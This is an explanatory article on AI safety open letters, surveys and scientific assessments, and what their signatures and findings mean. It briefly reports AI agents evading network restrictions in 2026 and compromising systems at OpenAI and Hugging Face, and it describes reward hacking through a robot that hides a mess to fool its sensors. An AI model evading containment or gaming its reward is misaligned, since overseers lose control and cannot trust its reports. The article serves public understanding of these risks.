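# Consensus statements and synthesis reports in AI safety

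## What are consensus and synthesis documents in AI safety?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Since 2015, researchers, company heads and government advisers have repeatedly signed or written joint texts stating what experts believe about these harms and what others should work on. One of the best known is 22 words long, while others exceed 150 pages, excluding references. Journalists, legislators and other researchers cite them all as the view of "the experts", although they were produced in very different ways and support different conclusions.

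A consensus document is a text whose authority rests on many people having agreed to it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of about 160 words asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) attributed the request to fear of two risks in combination: AI systems taking over much of the work of building their successors, and systems having goals their developers did not intend. The statement presents no data, but it shows that the signatories were willing to support the same request. Comments that some of them attached show that their reasons could differ widely. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, thought the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination, while Leo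 Gao of OpenAI wanted to slow what he saw as a "deadly race".

A synthesis document summarises existing research on a question, including where researchers disagree. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired an early example, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), to which 75 experts contributed. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. The report states that some experts thought a slowdown in progress by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. It did not resolve this disagreement, and contributors did not have to hold either view. Under its disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported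 the work.

Consensus statements and synthesis reports need different checks. A reader of *Pacing the Frontier* can check who signed it and exactly what they signed. Bengio's report cites studies for its claims, so a reader can check whether those studies support them. In practice the categories overlap, since synthesis documents also cite the number and standing of the people involved, and some consensus documents have long reference lists.

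### Five kinds of document

A few people at an advocacy or research organisation usually write the text of an open letter or one-sentence statement, then invite others to sign. The signatories may number a few hundred or tens of thousands. The text seldom exceeds a page or two and nearly always contains a request. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, has organised several of these documents. Its 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI called for more research on making AI systems reliable and useful to society. The institute also organised the conference that produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. Its pause letter of March 2023 called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems. Its Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all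 mental work, to last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely. A month earlier, the Global Call for AI Red Lines had asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for.

The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement of May 2023 is vaguer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reproduces its single sentence, which calls for reducing the danger of human extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", like the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposes no specific measure and isn't addressed to anyone in particular. That may help explain why the heads of three competing companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) opens with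 the statement and lists their names under it. Signatories of such documents aren't always AI experts. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Such a list is good evidence of a broad political coalition but not of how AI systems behave.

In a short multi-author paper, the writers are also the endorsers, because they endorse the paper by putting their names on it. These papers range from a few journal pages to about thirty, and their requests are mainly for other researchers and AI developers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by six authors, set out five practical research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, by 25 authors in the journal *Science* (2024), called for government oversight as well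 as research. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), some forty authors, including staff of rival companies, urged developers to preserve the ability to read the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer.

Agreed research agendas come out of meetings, and the main example is the Singapore Consensus, a list of technical research priorities that participants in a conference in Singapore agreed on in 2025 and revised in 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the revised version, including academics and staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. Its main part is about fifty pages long. The contributors ask for research and for money and information to support it. They present the text as a scientific agreement rather than a policy document.

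Unlike all of these, surveys of researchers never show respondents a common text. A small team writes the questions, each respondent answers alone, and the team publishes the totals, usually in a paper with a long appendix. Respondents endorse only their own answers, and the published results include no request. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run the best-known series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In October 2023 it emailed 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. A rate that low leaves room for non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't.

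The form of a survey question also affects the answers. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries a single open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* summarises the result in its subtitle, "Our survey suggests not". This need not contradict the AI Impacts survey, which asked for probabilities of named outcomes, because an open question elicits what comes to mind first.

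Some surveys come close to being consensus documents. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method with 272 experts. Participants in a Delphi study answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, so that their views can converge. Surveys can also cover policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

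International scientific assessments are the longest of these documents and the most restrained in their recommendations. The International AI Safety Report is a series that governments began at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. An interim version (Bengio, 2024) came first, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) led a team of more than 30 writers on the second full edition. An Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave only technical feedback on the draft, and neither its members nor their governments endorsed a policy. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

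The second body of this kind is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings. Their mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027. The preliminary report has 59 pages, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, and covers subjects from economics to child safety. Bengio and colleagues had meanwhile narrowed their 2026 edition to risks from the most capable systems, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

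The usual model for such bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Its reports use calibrated language, in which each word for likelihood or confidence has a stated meaning. Governments approve the summary for policymakers, a short section at the front of a report, line by line. In September 2024, UN advisers proposed a group of AI experts modelled on the IPCC (The Star, *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn*, 2024). The General Assembly set up the UN panel eleven months later.

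### The main documents by date

| Date | Document | Written or issued by | Kind | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Open letter on robust and beneficial AI | Future of Life Institute | Open letter | More research on reliable, useful AI |
| 2016 | Expert Survey on Progress in AI, first round | AI Impacts | Survey | None |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Six researchers | Short paper | Research on five problems |
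| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute conference | Open statement | Adherence to 23 principles |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Future of Life Institute | Open letter | Six-month halt to training the most powerful systems |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Center for AI Safety | One-sentence statement | Priority for extinction risk, with no named measure |
| October 2023 | Expert Survey on Progress in AI, third round | AI Impacts | Survey | None |
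| May 2024 | International AI Safety Report, interim version | Bengio as chair | Assessment | None |
| May 2024 | *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* | 25 researchers | Short paper | Safety research and government oversight |
| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report, first full edition | Writing team under Bengio | Assessment | None |
| May 2025 | Singapore Consensus | Conference participants | Research agenda | Research on agreed priorities |
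| July 2025 | *Chain of Thought Monitorability* | About 40 researchers | Short paper | Keep AI models' written reasoning readable |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Group of AI policy organisations | Open letter | International agreement by the end of 2026 |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | Short statement | Conditional ban on superintelligence |
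| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report, second full edition | Bengio and colleagues | Assessment | None |
| March 2026 | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Coalition of organisations | Open statement | Keep humans in charge of AI |
| June 2026 | Delphi study of AI risks | Saeri and colleagues | Survey | None |
| July 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assessment | None |
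| July 2026 | Singapore Consensus, revised | Conference participants | Research agenda | Research on updated priorities |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | AI company employees | Open statement | US support for tools to pace AI development |
| September 2026 | UN panel's first thematic brief | UN panel | Assessment | None; reviews options |

### Why the field relies on them

The simplest reason for these documents is that evidence about the most serious risks comes late. In 2024, Bengio described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science". Two years later, Bengio and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN panel presented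 governments with the same problem in July 2026. Officials who must decide without measurements rely on expert judgement, and a joint document spares them from choosing which expert to believe.

Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, illustrates the problem. The UN panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses a somewhat wider definition that covers any case where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Nobody can measure how often the severe form happens, because it has not happened. Partial precedents occurred between May and July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a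 platform for sharing AI models. The panel's September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, draws on company disclosures, an outside investigation and wider research to explain what happened, but gives no probability or date for anything worse.

Speed also matters. The panel published that brief about two months after the events, as an "advance unedited version" that it expected to update. The full reports go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Researchers call this kind of measure a time horizon. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. "Reliably" and "some tasks" are hedges that limit the strength of the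 claim, and a figure of this sort means little without them.

Competition gives people a reason to sign joint statements that has less to do with evidence. *Pacing the Frontier* says that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. An employee who privately favours a slower pace cannot tell how many colleagues at rival firms agree. A public list of names shows how many do, which seems to be what Schulman meant by common knowledge. Well-known signatories also bring publicity, though surveys can attract it without them. AI Impacts reports that the paper on its 2016 survey was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017.

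Other people cite these documents to support their own arguments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty, partly on the grounds that there is "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals depart from its developers' intentions, threatens catastrophe. As evidence, it cites the extinction statement, a percentage from the 2023 survey, a personal estimate by Bengio and remarks by the heads of AI companies. The extinction statement is about priorities, so signing it does not commit anyone to a probability. Only the survey sampled the field, and most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply.

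## How are open letters and risk statements written, and what does a signature mean?

Organisers settle the wording of an open letter before inviting people to sign it, so invitees can only sign the text as it stands or decline. The drafters therefore have to guess which claims would deter people from signing. Their guesses have varied considerably since 2015, and so has the meaning of a signature.

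### The 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015 and issued an open letter afterwards, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), lists Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founder of the institute, as its contact. It recommends research in general terms, with examples in an attached document. It mentions "potential pitfalls" without describing any, and does not mention extinction, superintelligence or regulation.

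That caution probably widened the letter's appeal. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, signed it, as did Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI. So did Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued for years that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The letter's main factual claim is that there is "broad consensus" that AI research is progressing steadily and that its effect on society will probably grow. It cites no survey for this, though few people in the field would have disputed it.

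On 11 January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge announced over 70 signatories in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). When *AI Magazine* printed the letter that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor reported nearly 7,000 signatories, including filmmakers, futurists and health-care professionals. The letter's signature counter later reached 11,251. The first 70 names are better evidence of what AI researchers thought in 2015 than the final total.

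The institute used a more elaborate method for its 23 Asilomar AI Principles, named after the Californian conference centre where participants debated them in January 2017. According to Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers condensed opinions from existing reports on how society should manage AI into a list, surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the list heavily. At the meeting, small groups discussed the principles and sometimes wrote several competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version. Each principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

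The 90% rule is therefore genuine, but it measures agreement on each principle separately, among the people at one conference. If up to 10% of participants could reject each of the 23 principles, every person present could have rejected two without any principle falling below the threshold. Participants could also support a principle grudgingly. Principle 19 states that, "there being no consensus", people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's future capabilities. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it as a scientist but said that it "bothers me", because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was more worried about job losses and terrorism.

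The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) later received 5,720 signatures, from people who had not necessarily attended the Asilomar conference. In its 2023 pause letter, the institute quoted one of the principles and called the set "widely-endorsed" without saying how it had measured support.

A different Asilomar conference, in April 2026, used no such threshold for its principles on AI in nuclear and biological security. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026), the conference secretariat adopted them "on the basis of deliberations" among more than 100 experts. By that wording, the secretariat is responsible for the text, but the wording doesn't show how many of the experts would have accepted each principle.

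### The pause letter

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter of March 2023, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They consulted AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as well as the heads of several non-profits working on AI. The other signatories had no part in writing the letter and first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign.

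Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is about 600 words long. Its central demand is for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It calls for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories do not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. The letter also lists seven minimum requirements for AI governance, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI and public funding for safety research.

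Each addition gave somebody a reason to object. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute replied that most researchers accept the total computation used in training as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, though the letter doesn't set one.

Somebody shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to publish it, and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, citing a report by Vice, lists China's president, Xi Jinping, and LeCun among the false names. LeCun had signed an earlier letter in 2015. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *FLI open letter Pause giant AI experiments*, complained that the organisers had not held submitted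 names back for verification.

The Future of Life Institute then tightened its procedure. It now puts every published signature through an email check, a filter for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of its vetting team. It labels people "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with them or they have publicly declared that they signed. An unlabelled name has passed the basic checks, but the institute has not confirmed it with the person.

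The number of people who signed the Future of Life Institute's six-month pause letter is uncertain. Reuters counted more than 1,800 signatures on 31 March 2023. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) reported more than 30,000 that September, and its online counter stood at 31,810 in August 2026. An interview study from the spring of 2023 put the number at over 50,000 within two months of publication. That higher figure may include submissions the institute had not yet checked, so the institute's lower figure is safer to quote.

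### Why people signed the pause letter

The interview study *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) is the best evidence on what these signatures meant. Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for a course at MIT, where both were students. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories personally. People without time for an interview could fill in a form.

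The longer form asked why people had signed, what outcome they wanted and what should happen next. It also asked them to rate statements from 1 to 5, including that the letter reflected their own thoughts and that signatories were largely united in their view of AI. It had separate items on whether a moratorium was necessary and whether one would happen, two views that a signature alone does not distinguish.

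Many interviewees liked the idea of a pause. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it wise to give everybody "a chance to breathe a bit". But almost none had signed with much hope of getting a pause, and several thought a six-month pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. Most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

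They signed because they wanted a public warning about the speed of AI development, but had various audiences in mind. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when rivals were not. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, expected nothing from a thousand signatures but hoped to prompt regulators to act. Baeza-Yates saw that the famous names would attract public attention. James Koppel, a software researcher who feared human extinction, wanted to persuade even one more person to take the risks seriously. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that on average its sentiment matched his own.

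Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample is very small and biased. About a quarter of the people they emailed contributed, MIT is overrepresented, and early signatories may differ from the tens of thousands who came later. The study can't show what share of all signatories wanted a pause, but it does show that well-informed people signed the letter while rejecting its main request. The signature count therefore overstates support for that request by an unknown amount. The institute concedes in its FAQs that not all signatories agree with it "a hundred percent", and the FAQs carry a disclaimer that they may not reflect signatories' views.

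### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

The pause letter also relied on the authority of people who hadn't signed it. Its opening sentence says that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and a note lists twelve works in support. The first is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that large language models string together likely sequences of words without understanding them, and warned about biased output and the environmental cost of building ever larger models. They were concerned about flawed systems that people trust too much.

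Reuters reported their objections nine days after the letter's date, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Mitchell said the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. Gebru and Bender criticised it on Twitter, where Bender called some of its claims "unhinged". All four authors also published a formal response. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work is cited in the same note, also objected. She said AI does not need human-level intelligence to worsen threats such as nuclear war and climate change, which was the point of her paper.

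Tegmark replied that citing people "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. That is a reasonable rule, but the citation of *Stochastic Parrots* fails it. The sentence is about systems with human-competitive intelligence, and the paper denies that language models have such intelligence. Other cited researchers were content, including Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who stood by the letter.

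### One sentence instead of several demands

Two months later the Center for AI Safety tried the opposite approach with its extinction statement. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the statement had more than 350 signatories on 30 May, the day of its release. Hendrycks told The New York Times, in a remark The Verge repeated, that the organisers had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that "dilutes the message". In The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, he also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private.

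The shorter text attracted people who would hardly have signed the pause letter, including the heads of three rival AI companies that the letter had asked to stop work on their most valuable products. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) also lists Microsoft's chief technology officer, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and a former president of Estonia among the signatories. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, did not sign this one, and neither did anyone at Meta. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Fortune that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and still hoped it might deal with one such challenge in time.

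The table sets out what each text commits its signatories to.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words |
| Who should act | AI laboratories, then governments if the laboratories do not | Nobody in particular |
| What a signatory accepts | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |
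| | A government moratorium if laboratories do not pause quickly | The risk belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
| | Shared safety protocols and seven governance measures | |
| | The claim that laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" | |
| What a signatory does not accept | An end to AI research in general | Any probability or date |
| | Withdrawal of AI systems already on the market | Any account of how extinction would happen |
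| | Any probability of extinction | A pause, a law or any other measure |

The extinction statement attracted broad support by leaving almost every practical question open. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted at the time that it did not specify the risks, their severity, possible remedies or who should be responsible for them, so a legislator who fully agreed with it would still not know what to vote for. The pause letter proposed many measures legislators could vote for, but its signatories disagreed about much of it, so a signature is weak evidence of support for any single demand. Signing the extinction statement is clearer evidence of agreement, because someone who signs a single sentence has presumably read it and is unlikely to agree with only half of it.

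The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* divides its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", which helps readers count only the specialists. It does not separate signatories by employer. John Schulman, then at OpenAI, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind are both in the scientists' group, so a reader looking for experts without a commercial interest has to check the names one at a time.

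### Self-interest and distraction

One common criticism is that these warnings serve companies' commercial interests. A warning that AI might end humanity makes a company's products sound immensely powerful and places the danger in future systems rather than those on sale now, and an executive can sign it without accepting any new duty. Critics could point to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. DW reported that he had often called for regulation in the months before the statement, yet threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's planned AI law, then partly retracted the threat.

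The pause letter faced a similar charge. PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, and some people suspected that Musk wanted to slow a competitor down. Tegmark called the idea "quite hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

These suspicions are more plausible for the extinction statement than for the pause letter. The leading laboratories would have lost money and perhaps their advantage in a six-month halt, while corporate signatories lost nothing by signing the extinction statement. But the suspicions apply to only some of the signatories. A chief executive's signature is weak evidence that the risk is real, because the executive may gain from saying so, but Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor who also signed, had no company to promote. It is also not obvious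 that executives gain from telling the public that their own product could kill everyone. The New York Times described their position as "unusual", since many were racing to build the technology they wanted governments to regulate more tightly.

The other common criticism is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring those harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the arguments on each side. Some critics say that concern with existential risk has "hijacked" the debate, diverting regulators, researchers and funders, and that it helps companies responsible for present harms to recruit staff. Some argue that elites worry about extinction because other harms from AI are unlikely to reach them.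 People concerned about extinction answer that those who dismiss the risk have given no sound argument for doing so, and that fixing only today's harms could be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

The organisers deny that anyone has to choose between addressing current harms and addressing future risks. The Future of Life Institute's FAQs list discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and environmental damage as harms that merit work, and mention the institute's support for the EU's AI law. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* likewise called it crucial to address harms people were already experiencing. The extinction statement itself is a single sentence that mentions none of this, and far more people read it than the press release. The pause letter does mention propaganda and job losses.

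Struckman and Kupiec's interviews count against the claim that signatories neglect present harms. Their interviewees spoke at length about misinformation, fraud, unemployment and the power of large companies, and Vardi wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger" whether or not doomsday was coming. But the claim that the letters distract from present harms is about their effect on readers, legislators and funders, which can't be determined from the signatories' own worries. That effect depends partly on whether the total attention and money for AI risks is fixed. If it is, a letter about extinction takes some away from work on bias, whereas a letter that increases the total might help both. Bristow and colleagues list this among the two groups' disagreements, but also find that both groups support many of the same policies.

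### Red lines and superintelligence

The organisers of the two main appeals of 2025 seem to have learned from these arguments. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI ran the call for AI red lines, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). They launched it on 22 September 2025 with more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations.

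The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists mass unemployment, disinformation, the manipulation of children and human rights violations alongside engineered pandemics and the loss of human control. That range may explain why its signatories include both Kate Crawford, a scholar known for her work on AI's labour and environmental costs, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The text calls for an international agreement, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026, but doesn't name any red lines. The accompanying FAQ gives examples, such as a ban on letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons, but states that the campaign endorses none in particular and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. A signature therefore means agreement that there should be limits, but not agreement to any specific limit.

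The organisers also avoided the pause letter's trouble with false names. They invite only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" to sign, and they take up to 48 hours to review each submission before publishing it. The list has since grown to more than 300 people and 90 organisations. It is far shorter than the pause letter's, but a reader can identify nearly everyone on it.

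A month later, the Future of Life Institute sought many signatures for a short text. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* is 30 words long and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted without "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, and strong public support. It includes no list of governance measures and no fixed period for people to dispute. An introductory paragraph describes the aim as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

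Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

The signatories did not agree on what they had signed. In the launch announcement on the institute's website, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Tegmark says that experts "want to ban" superintelligence. On the same page, Russell says that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that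 he wanted nobody to build it until the risk of everyone dying was very low, though not zero. The statement's conditional wording let all of them sign, and each can quote it in support of a somewhat different policy.

The signature count needs as much care as the pause letter's. The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 signatures at launch on 22 October 2025. The statement's own website has shown 71,390, while the institute's main website has shown 106,385 and later 134,015. Part of the gap may be because the pages were updated at different times. The 71,390 included 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post published on launch day, plex (2025) observed that Ekō seemed to check names less strictly. None of these totals measures how many signatories know anything about AI.

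In 2026, some organisers gave readers more information about signatories. AI company staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could attach comments, which made their differing reasons public. The roughly 4,440 signatories of the Leiden Declaration, which concerns AI's effects on scientific research rather than its dangers, could also attach comments. Its list marks many names as having a verified email address. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute hides the number of signatures on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in its list of open letters.

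### Who could certify a scientific consensus?

The superintelligence statement would make broad agreement among scientists a condition for lifting a legal prohibition. But it doesn't specify who would decide whether they agree, or what share of them would count as "broad". It is also unclear what they would have to agree on, because the definition of superintelligence varies. The statement's introduction describes it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the launch announcement says "most" cognitive tasks. A system could meet the looser "most" definition years before it met the stricter one.

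A survey is one way to look for consensus on superintelligence, but somebody would have to choose whom to ask, and that choice would greatly influence the result. The institute's own 90% rule at Asilomar worked because there was a fixed list of attendees. Company researchers would know the most about the system but would often hold shares in its developer, so leaving them out would remove the conflict of interest along with much of the expertise. Low response is also a problem, as it was for AI Impacts in 2023.

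An international assessment might carry more weight. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel already review evidence on loss of control. But neither has a mandate to certify a technology as safe, and both avoid telling governments what to do. If their finding could end a ban, governments and companies would have strong reasons to fight over who sat on the panel.

The wording also favours caution, because the prohibition cannot be lifted without scientific consensus. A determined minority of scientists might therefore block a system that most of their colleagues considered safe. Mowshowitz would probably accept that risk, given the stakes. Developers would object that scientists seldom reach broad agreement about a machine nobody has built, and that nobody could gather the missing evidence without building something close to it.

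Russell's reading suggests a more workable arrangement. Regulators of medicines and nuclear power stations set a standard of evidence, require the applicant to meet it and take responsibility for the decision, without polling scientists before they grant a licence. A government could regulate superintelligence the same way, with scientists advising on the standard and reviewing the evidence. That would replace the statement's "broad scientific consensus" with the judgement of an official body, and some of the people who signed to stop superintelligence might not accept that.

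## How do short papers and research agendas select their claims?

Writers of short papers and research agendas have many more candidate problems than they can use, so they need a rule for choosing. One team chose problems that researchers could start experiments on immediately. The Singapore Consensus is limited to what more than a hundred people from rival companies and countries could broadly accept, and its list is much longer.

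### Problems ready for experiments

Public debate about AI accidents was plentiful by 2016, but little of it gave machine learning researchers anything to test. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, aimed to highlight a few problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems. The team defined an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. They sorted accidents by where in the design process things went wrong and described them in standard machine learning terms.

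"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates its five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its instructions did not mention vases (a negative side effect), or cover up a mess so that its sensors register a clean floor (reward hacking). Its owner cannot check every action, so it has to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight). It should not experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional change, meaning that conditions in use differ from those in training).

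*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* drew its evidence mostly from other people's research. According to a later critique, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), it surveyed 170 papers and proposed a subset of problems that deserved attention. It claimed that the problems were open, that researchers could study them and that they would matter more as AI took on more important work. The argument did not depend on how often AI accidents happened. Readers could accept these claims without any view on superintelligence, which probably helped others to adopt the list. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) organises its account of AI safety around the same five problems.

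Research problems chosen to suit a laboratory may leave out much of what goes wrong when systems are used. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* names several topics that other researchers had called priorities but that the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* omit, including containment, error tolerance and superintelligence. Deliberate misuse is also left out, because it falls outside the definition of an accident. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the five with a 2022 list by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which also covers monitoring and the wider setting in which a system operates. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* tests three of the definitions against real cases and concentrates on aspects of those cases that existing frameworks handle badly.

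### Asking for more, and asking for less

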